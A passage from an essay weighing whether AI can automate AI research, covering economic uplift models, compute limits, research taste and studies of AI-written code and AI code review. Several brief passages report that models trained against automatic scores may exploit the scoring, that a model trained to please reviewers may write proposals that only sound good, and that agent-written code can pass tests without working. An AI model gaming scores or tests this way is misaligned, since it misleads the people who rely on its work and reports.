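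That conclusion depends on measuring how hard a task is to automate by its length. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But Ord notes that METR's tasks take at most 16 hours, and that a model could do well on them and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Deciding which line of research to abandon may take five minutes yet be harder to automate than a week of programming. If so, the human share of the work could shrink much more slowly than Tadepalli's model predicts.

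### When computing power is the limit

Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments. If computing power is scarce, adding more researchers, human or AI, may hardly help. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of computing power and 100 units of labour, half from people and half from AI. Under the same formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, but with total labour and computing power as the inputs, output is 1.98. Removing either all the people or all the AI lowers output by only about 1%. Doubling the labour raises it by 0.5%, while doubling the computing power nearly doubles it.

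People would add almost nothing in this laboratory, even though AI was no better than they were, because the queue for experiments would be full without them. But the example assumes that all labour is equally good. If people's research taste made each experiment 10% more informative, they would add about 10% to progress, even if AI proposed a thousand ideas for every one of theirs. A shortage of computing power therefore reduces the value of extra ideas and may raise the value of choosing well among them.

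Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a product. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, earlier tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. Tadepalli says the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

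Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a shortage of computing power might not stop AI researchers. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less computing power. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large number of AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

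They also acknowledge that small experiments may become less informative as the best models grow, because some algorithms might help only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms stop improving AI altogether until the company has more computing power for training. Human and AI researchers could then do little except improve the hardware or raise money to buy more.

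### From lines of code to research output

Researchers can also use production functions to estimate uplift from a company's figures. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa set out to estimate the uplift this implied across all of a researcher's work, including tasks other than coding.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI didn't help with the other half, and that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. At an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, the formula is

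U = M^β,

where U is uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

The uplift estimate hardly depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers gain less from extra code and move their time to other work. To still produce eight times as much code, they must code about 23 times as fast, and their uplift is 2.75. At an elasticity of 2, they spend more time coding, need to be only 4.8 times as fast, and have an uplift of 2.91. Kwa notes that the estimates are close partly by coincidence, because 8 is near e², where small changes in elasticity make almost no difference.

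An elasticity of zero is impossible under these assumptions. It would mean that every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Instant coding would then let researchers spend all their time on the other work. They could do twice as much research, as in Amdahl's law, and would need only twice as much code.

The share of time spent coding matters far more. Uplift would be about 1.9 if that share was 30% instead of 50%, and about 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

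The quality of the code is also in doubt. In an earlier METR trial, the ten developers who could be compared wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa then estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 using a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code.

Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, such as a tool to diagram a project, because it now takes so little effort. The method assumes that they divide their time to produce the most research. If they code more because they enjoy working with AI, the amount of code overstates its value. Kwa estimates that coding agents give an uplift of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

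Research as a whole would speed up by less. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. An uplift of 2.83 would then make research 1.77 times as fast with the same computing power, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Like other uplift figures, these don't measure what AI could do alone. Kwa's basic formula leaves half of the original work entirely to people, so output would be zero without them, no matter how much code AI wrote.

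## Can AI choose what to research?

The economic models don't specify which tasks AI would take over last. A common answer is research taste, where Anthropic says people have the advantage "for now". A METR assessment of four leading AI companies, cited in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. AI could be good at designing experiments but poor at picking problems.

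### Skills that nobody has written down

In the 1960s the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. We can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and thought scientists relied on it too, for example when they sense that a problem is promising before they can say why. If he was right, papers and textbooks contain only part of what a good researcher knows, and a model trained on them would miss the rest.

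In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using published descriptions alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. Some copied its short electrical leads without knowing that the length mattered.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra about when AI could keep itself running without people. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know something specific, such as the settings that one machine needs.

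Cotra replied that companies would train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable. She added that AI might also learn well enough to work out an unfamiliar task from textbooks and trial and error, even if it did badly at first.

Her first reply is stronger than it may sound, because a skill that nobody can explain can still be learned. Computers learned from examples how to recognise faces, although nobody ever managed to write down the rules. *The bitter lesson of AI research* quotes Richard Sutton, who calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that researchers should build methods that can discover this complexity instead of trying to put it in by hand. People also learn taste largely from examples. Collins's laser builders learned from a working laser and its builder, and doctoral students learn by watching which ideas their supervisors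 drop.

It then matters whether AI has access to the right examples. Published papers are a poor source because they mostly leave out the ideas that researchers gave up on. But AI research happens largely on computers, so it leaves far more of a record than laser building did. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, collected sequences of decisions from real projects and tried to make models better at predicting the next decision. They scored each prediction on whether it named the right part of the project, the right kind of action and the right details. This scoring rewards a model for imitating researchers, including their mistakes. The records also lack any reasons that nobody typed.

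### Slow and noisy feedback

A chess programmer can find out within days whether a patch works, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. The research may also succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with that choice. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes the problem as a lack of clear signals for learning and evaluating research taste.

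A researcher's results can be a weak signal of their success rate. Suppose 10% of one researcher's projects succeed and 20% of another's do. To have a good chance of telling them apart by their results, you would need about 200 projects from each, which would take 40 years at five projects a year.

Expert opinion is quicker but also noisy. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. After the researchers discussed their differences in pairs, agreement was 68% among the preferences they felt strongly about.

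An idea may not work even when experts agree that it is good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend around 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Nineteen of the ideas came from experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the work began, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, other reviewers gave the finished AI projects 3.4 and the human ones 4.0. The AI ideas' scores clearly fell more, though the final difference was small enough to be due to chance. The model is now very old, so these scores are little evidence about current AI. But they do show that a model trained to please reviewers could learn to write proposals that only sound good.

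People face the same slow feedback and still acquire taste, mostly by learning from other people's results. AI can learn from many more results than any person could read about. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and the benchmark results showing which had done better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. Its accuracy at predicting the better-performing idea rose from about 52%, close to chance, to 77%.

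Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 experts on 45 harder pairs about language models. The system got 29 right, while the experts, voting in groups of five, got 22, about as many as guessing would give. The sample is small, and guessing would produce 29 or more correct answers about 4% of the time. On unpublished projects, which the model could not have seen, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

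*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trains models in a similar way, using results from public leaderboards. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations instead, and reports that a model trained on them could also judge papers from later years and unfamiliar fields. But citations measure what other researchers noticed, which may be a fashionable topic rather than a good idea.

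So there is enough feedback to teach a model something, but most of it is about ideas that someone had already thought worth testing and publishing. Few papers report the directions that led nowhere. Choosing the better of two published ideas is also easier than finding a good one among everything a laboratory could try next.

### Ideas outside the training data

A model that has learned from existing research might be able to recombine it but never go beyond it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas". He points to Move 37, a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played against a human champion in 2016. Ten years later, he could not think of a more impressive flash of insight from an AI.

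Clark wrote this in the spring of 2026, before Claude's 3SUM algorithm and OpenAI's separate approach to the Euler equations. Those results are strong evidence that AI can have an important new idea in mathematics. But Clark had already suggested that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI, so the results may not be much evidence about AI research.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in AI research itself. They had a model classify 540 solutions that 18 other models had submitted to research tasks. A solution counted as "invented" if at least one part of its structure did not exist in the literature. None of the models' solutions met that standard, and neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component's structure. The tasks apparently didn't require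 invention, or 40 hours of computing weren't enough for it, so the result can't show that people have an ability AI lacks.

Kanke gave agents more freedom. Six recent models, each working alone and as a team, read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper. Another agent then ran them. Two thirds of the experiments built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all put the same check first, both alone and in teams. Kanke didn't give the task to human researchers, who might also have started with that obvious check.

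Anthropic argues, in a piece that Clark co-wrote, that AI research may not need many radical ideas. Its two recent examples of such ideas are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input. Such ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at much of this work.

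This is a good reason to think that AI could make progress alone, but a weaker reason to think that people would add nothing. If people produce a major idea once every five years on average, at random times, a two-year removal test would miss it about two times in three. In those cases, the laboratory would seem to do fine without its researchers during the test but fall behind later.

### Many cheap tries instead of a few good ones

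AI may not need good research taste if it can try enough ideas. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, where programs that searched very deeply defeated Kasparov, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.

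Sutton's lesson is about what to build into an AI system, so applying it to the choice of research projects means extending it. The lesson also depends on computing getting steadily cheaper. During a single project, the amount of computing available is roughly fixed, so human knowledge can be the best way to get more out of it.

Suppose a researcher tries 10 ideas a month and 1 in 10 works, while an agent tries 500 and 1 in 200 works. The researcher averages one success a month and the agent averages 2.5. But the agent needs 200 trials for each success, while the researcher needs 10, so the agent's advantage depends on what a trial costs.

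Jaffe and Sherburn priced an expert's time at $119 an hour and a GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models, at $2.50 an hour. If the researcher spends eight hours on each idea, that costs $952. Say the agent spends $5. With c as the computing cost of a trial, a success costs

10 × ($952 + c) for the researcher and 200 × ($5 + c) for the agent.

| Computing per trial | Cost of computing per trial | Researcher's cost per success | Agent's cost per success |
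|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU-hour | $2.50 | $9,545 | $1,500 |
| 18 GPU-hours | $45 | $9,970 | $10,000 |
| 100 GPU-hours | $250 | $12,020 | $51,000 |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | $25,000 | $259,520 | $5,001,000 |

The agent is cheaper than the researcher when each trial takes less than about 18 GPU-hours. When trials are very expensive, the agent costs nearly 20 times as much because it needs 20 times as many trials. A laboratory might therefore leave small experiments to agents and still want a person to choose the large training runs.

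With the same numbers, the researcher accounts for a smaller share of progress as the laboratory runs more trials. If the laboratory can run 500 trials a month, agents alone produce 2.5 successes. Giving 10 of those trials to the researcher raises the total to 3.45, so removing the researcher would reduce the laboratory's progress by 28%. With only 100 trials a month, the reduction would be 66%. With 5,000 trials and enough agents to fill them, it would be 4%, even though the researcher's judgement is just as good.

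This assumes that the agent keeps producing new ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to 2025, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. When they had two of the models write up to 17 times as many proposals, the share of human ideas that the proposals matched rose only slightly and then levelled off. If the agent's 500 tries contained only 200 different ideas, it would average one success a month, no more than the researcher.

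The example also assumes that a success is easy to recognise. If 5% of useless ideas looked good by luck, the agent's 500 tries would produce about 25 false successes along with the 2.5 real ones. The researcher's ten tries would produce fewer than one false success on average.

An AI agent can do better than chance at choosing which solutions to test. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on 20 machine learning tasks. At each step, their agent wrote 15 candidate solutions but ran only one. On a scale where 1 equals the best published result, the agent averaged 0.684 after 24 hours when it picked at random. The average rose to 0.711 when the same language model compared the candidates first, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments. Running all 15 and keeping the best gave 0.748, not counting the extra computing time.

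The pilots therefore captured about 70% of what perfect short-term choices would have gained. Both methods of choosing reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours. Foster and colleagues used a fairly small open model, so even modest research taste can replace much trial and error.

### Comparisons with researchers' own choices

The best-known comparison comes from Anthropic, which examined sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged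 better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the figure was 64%.

The 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly. A colleague who was exactly as good as a researcher, but made mistakes at different times, would win 75% of comparisons on the worse half of the researcher's decisions and 25% on the better half.

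Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Both results are somewhat below those of the imaginary colleague, though the comparison is rough because nobody knows how extreme the chosen moments were. If all research consisted of these two kinds of moment, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, detours would have to make up more than 68% of it for the model to win half the time overall.

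Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, either. The judge could see where the researcher's step had led but had to imagine where Claude's would have led, so any failures in Claude's suggestions stayed hidden. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because the models were tested on the same moments.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A person or a model chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt at each task.

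Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same score, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. On this measure, the leading models' performance has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months.

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also depended on a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so the lower figure isn't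 a fair comparison with people. With only four tasks, the drop could also be chance.

Models do worse at judging whole proposals. For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. The test measures only agreement, since nobody carried out the proposals to see who was right. In Wen and colleagues' study, which did have right answers, the experts did no better than chance.

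Agents also show little skill at ranking their own ideas. In Kanke's study, an agent's top-ranked experiment was the one that three AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. But taking the first experiment the agent had written down worked about as well as using its ranking.

Zhong and colleagues report the largest gap. The ideas in AI proposals matched those in 2026 papers only 18% as well as the papers' ideas matched each other. The proposals often addressed the same problem as a human paper but rarely took the same approach. Matching human ideas is a doubtful measure of taste, though, because Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched more human ideas than the others but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

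The reviewers' ratings are better evidence. Eleven people scored 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave the AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the human papers 71, while the scores for presentation were close (58 and 63). But the papers described finished work, and their authors had presumably dropped many ideas that failed, whereas the proposals hadn't been filtered this way. Also, most of the models were small or cheap, and well behind the best available.

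### Does AI lack taste, or just have less of it?

AI can probably have at least some taste in research. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts did, and a model trained on past results predicted which ideas would work. Neither test measured how well AI chooses problems, which some might say is what taste really means. But choosing a problem also requires predicting what will work and what it will be worth, so if AI can learn to do this for experiments, it can probably learn to do it for problems eventually.

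The evidence better supports the claim that AI currently has less taste than good researchers, if the claim is limited to choosing problems and directions. This evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because several used weak models and some measured only agreement with people. Companies don't let agents set the research agenda, but that is also weak evidence because they may just be cautious. METR's assessment dates from early 2026 and may be out of date.

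Nobody has shown that taste will be the last bottleneck. Anthropic suggests it could be one more thing that AI fails at for a while and then learns, like explaining why a joke is funny. Rapid progress on TasteVal supports that view for designing experiments, though Jaffe and Sherburn warn that choosing problems may improve more slowly. Taste would also matter less if trials took fewer resources, even if AI's taste never improved. In both cases, something else, such as computing power or checking results, could hold research back for longer than taste does.

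Kanke proposes a more direct test of taste than any of these studies. Agents and human researchers would get the same budget, divide it among their own ideas, and revise their plans after the first results. The test would compare how well each group spent its budget.

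## Can AI judge whether work is good enough?

After choosing an idea, a researcher has to decide exactly what the new code must do, whether an apparent improvement is real, and whether the change is safe to keep. In chess engine development, Fishtest shows whether an improvement is real, and people still decide the rest.

### Work that is cheap to check

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separated software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources from those that can't. He thought the best public models could finish easy-to-verify tasks that needed no new ideas about half the time, even if they would take a person between a month and several years. Those tasks were around 20 times as long as the ones the models could finish half the time in METR's tests. He had expected them to be about four times as long.

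When work is easy to check, companies can reward correct solutions in training, and an agent can find its own mistakes as it works. The agent writes tests, runs its program, fixes whatever fails and tries again, so a bad decision delays the project but rarely ruins it. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit matters more. In his view, AI does much worse when its developers can check a task but the AI can't, and only somewhat worse than that when the task is hard for anyone to check.

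He gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On an AI research task, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. That task was also easy to check, but it meant improving something that people had already optimised well. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding how long to spend on each.

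In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents must rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Hidden tests compare each rebuilt program's output with the original's. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, a job the researchers think would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But no model could rebuild any of the largest programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The originals are open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training.

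Tasks like these may also be easy for AI because they split into small parts. The bioinformatics toolkit has over 40 commands, and agents can build them more or less one at a time. Greenblatt notes that a lot of software is just a large number of separate things to do, while software that relies on difficult algorithms is harder to build piece by piece. If AI succeeds mainly because the work splits up, better automatic checks won't help much with work that someone has to think through as a whole. Claude's 3SUM algorithm suggests that splitting isn't the full explanation, because Claude found it in one session and a proof is easy to check without being made up of many small tasks. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare tasks that are equally easy to check but differ in how easily they split up.

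Greenblatt considers only a small part of AI research cheap to check, including writing faster code for a precisely specified experiment, building simple internal tools, and improving prompts when there is a good benchmark. Speeding up a full-scale training run often doesn't qualify, because checking the change requires another expensive run. He expected that AI that excelled only at cheap-to-check work would speed up AI companies moderately, until something else limited their progress.

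### Code that passes its tests

Tests cover only the problems their writers thought of. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff examined 15 attempts, four of which had passed, and found none that a project could merge (add to its code) without more work. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing attempt, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the projects' developers had taken to do the whole task. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

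METR (2026) later had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. That adjustment was large, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models had one attempt each with no feedback, so METR did not conclude that AI was incapable of writing acceptable code.

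Newer models do better but still fall short. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of 36 projects write tasks and list what a solution needs before they would merge it. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that asks for a single function to print every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each long warning would go to the new place.

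Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 later scored 29.3%, compared with 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which grades solutions with tests. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the tests miss. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on a new, harder version of the first benchmark, at 45.5%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that models still struggle to work out what a user wants and to respect unstated requirements. For example, a model might fix a bug in one place and leave the same bug in similar code nearby.

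Human standards aren't a perfect reference either. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project had merged, partly because closer review kept finding mistakes. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular fix, so other good solutions may fail them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 changes proposed by agents and found that some rejections had more to do with a project's way of working than with the code.

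### Better numbers without better results

A measure can improve without the thing it stands for improving. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that agents wrote to make software faster and that projects accepted. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change worked.

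The same thing can happen to a whole company. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After a company introduced coding agents, its developers produced 30% more code on average, but the rate at which it finished planned tasks and features did not change significantly, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Slower review offset much of the gain. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from proposing a change to merging it rose from 7 days to 10.5. Most of the data predates current models, but it shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of progress.

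An AI laboratory could have this problem if it let agents improve a model against a set of benchmarks. METR warned in 2025 that training against automatic scores could encourage models to exploit the scoring without becoming more useful in practice.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a project right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the project. The chance of getting through 100 steps is

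0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Over 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000.

Now suppose the agent checks each step, notices a share c of its errors, and redoes the step whenever it notices one. The chance that a step ends up right rises to

0.99/(1 − 0.01c).

| Share of errors noticed | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
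| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that notices 90% of its errors can take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Greenblatt argues that with good enough error recovery, an agent may be able to complete tasks of any length.

But the agent may miss the same kind of error every time. If it has misunderstood what the user wants, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work. Suppose half of its errors are of a kind it always misses, and it notices 90% of the others. It then notices only 45% of its errors overall, and its chance of completing 100 steps is 57%.

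Real failures also don't seem to be spread evenly. If every step carried the same risk, an agent that could finish a year-long task half the time would finish tasks of nearly two months 90% of the time. Greenblatt expected a far wider gap by the end of 2026, with AI finishing easy-to-verify tasks of years or even decades half the time but reaching 90% only on tasks of hours or days. He attributes this mostly to some tasks being hard for AI, rather than to random slips. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks those were would be useful even if agents did all the others.

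An error can also do damage without stopping the project. In SlopCodeBench, agents extend their own earlier code in stages. Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, passed the core tests at 54% of the stages but the full set at only 22%. An agent that runs only the core tests will build the next stage on faults it hasn't noticed.

### Faults that appear only in use

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A system that books travel, for example, will meet situations its designers never imagined. It can learn to handle them, but often only by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time. Meanwhile, people may not tolerate its failures, especially if each one costs them money. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says AI research tools became useful sooner than shopping agents partly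 because a poor report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

Evidence from ordinary software gives his argument some support. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a New Relic survey in which technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own developers' code at the time of review. But the same study found that the AI-written code caused nearly twice as many critical problems once it was running. New Relic sells software that monitors running systems, so it has an interest in that result.

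Cotra replied that AI might learn most of what it needs from games, programming and other simulated tasks, and from being used inside the AI companies. She also thinks that where AI first has dramatic effects matters more than when the most cautious industries adopt it. A company could use its AI almost entirely to build better AI, and people outside the company would see little of this until the results arrived.

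They partly agree on what would settle the matter. Narayanan said that broad success in carrying skills over from games or simulations would count against his view, as would an agent that was reliable at something like shopping. The agent would count even if it were far too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. When Cotra asked about AI companies letting their systems lead teams and control large sums of money, he said that would be "really strong evidence" and would change his mind on much of what they had discussed.

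The argument applies less to AI research than to travel or medicine. Agents can run many experiments entirely on computers, and an AI company is itself a real organisation where they deal with bugs and demanding users. Some faults may still appear only in a full-sized training run or after millions of people start using a model.

Even where the limit applies, it doesn't show that people are needed, because a three-month test delays people and AI systems equally. People would add something only if they could foresee faults that AI would miss or learn more from each test than AI could.

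### How many faults do people and AI catch?

Code review is one of the few kinds of judgement where researchers can count the mistakes. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged and missed the other half, which were found only later. AI agents then reviewed the original changes without being told that they contained bugs. In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

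These figures allow a rough removal test. People alone caught 50% of the bugs. With the AI's help they would have caught

50% + 0.642 × 50% = 82.1%.

That would fall to 71.9% without the people and to 50% without the AI. On this set of bugs, review would have passed the point Cotra calls parity.

But people caught exactly half only because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of each kind. If human reviewers catch a share h of all bugs, they add only the ones the AI misses, or 0.204h of the total. That is about 6 percentage points if h is 30%, and at most about 20. The set also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. On private code from one large company, the agents' detection rate fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there could be found only with knowledge of the rest of the project.

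People and AI may not combine as neatly as in this sum. In an experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

Other studies give lower or more mixed results. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best systems caught about a third of known defects, and it recommends using them to help human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. All the changes had got past whatever review the projects did at the time.

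Reviewers have a harder job when the code has already passed its tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 55 wrong and 35 correct changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but the wrong ones generally failed a stricter set. Claude Opus 5.5 did best but still accepted 45% of the wrong changes. However, for 32 of the 55, the stricter tests may have required something the task didn't specify, so some of those changes may have been acceptable.

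Such a reviewer is useful but can't guarantee much. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 17% of the AI-written Django changes that pass the usual tests are wrong. Suppose a reviewer rejects 55% of those and 9% of the correct ones, which are roughly the average rates across the study. About 9% of the changes it accepts would still be wrong.

Using two models to review code catches slightly more bugs than using one. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports a GitHub test in which GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with a budget of $3 per review, together caught 66.2% of critical bugs. The best single-model setup caught 61.3%, so the two models evidently miss many of the same bugs.

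Adding AI reviewers can also create more work for people. Help Net Security describes a search for security flaws in networking software in which automatic analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 possible flaws. Checking them took about 80 hours and confirmed 99.

These studies provide much less evidence about how often people catch faults. Human reviewers let through the nine speed improvements that didn't work, and METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers because an agent can take in a project's whole history and never gets tired. These advantages haven't yet made AI reviewers reliable.

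### Someone to answer for the result

LLVM is an open-source project for building compilers, which are programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. It accepts AI-written contributions only if a person reads and reviews the work before asking anyone else to look at it, and can answer questions about it. That person counts as the author and is "fully accountable". The rule bans agents that post in the project's online spaces without human approval.

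A rule requiring human approval of code can serve two purposes. People may catch errors that AI misses, though this matters less as AI reviewers improve. A project may also want someone who can explain the code, repair it later and take responsibility if it fails. This second purpose doesn't depend on people being better at finding bugs, so a laboratory could keep requiring human approval even after it no longer improved the code.

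LLVM's own explanation is more practical. Its maintainers have little time, and anyone who submits unchecked AI output leaves the checking to them. This reason would matter less if software could do the checking, and LLVM already allows for this to some extent. It exempts a bot that maintains certain build files, and it praises a contribution that came with a proof from Alive2, an automatic checking tool. LLVM also bars the use of AI to fix problems set aside for beginners, because the project needs new people to learn from them.

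Accountability means little if the responsible person doesn't understand the work. The company LeadDev surveyed 377 software engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. According to Inc. Russia, 82% said staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand, but only 26% were confident they understood it as well as code written by people.

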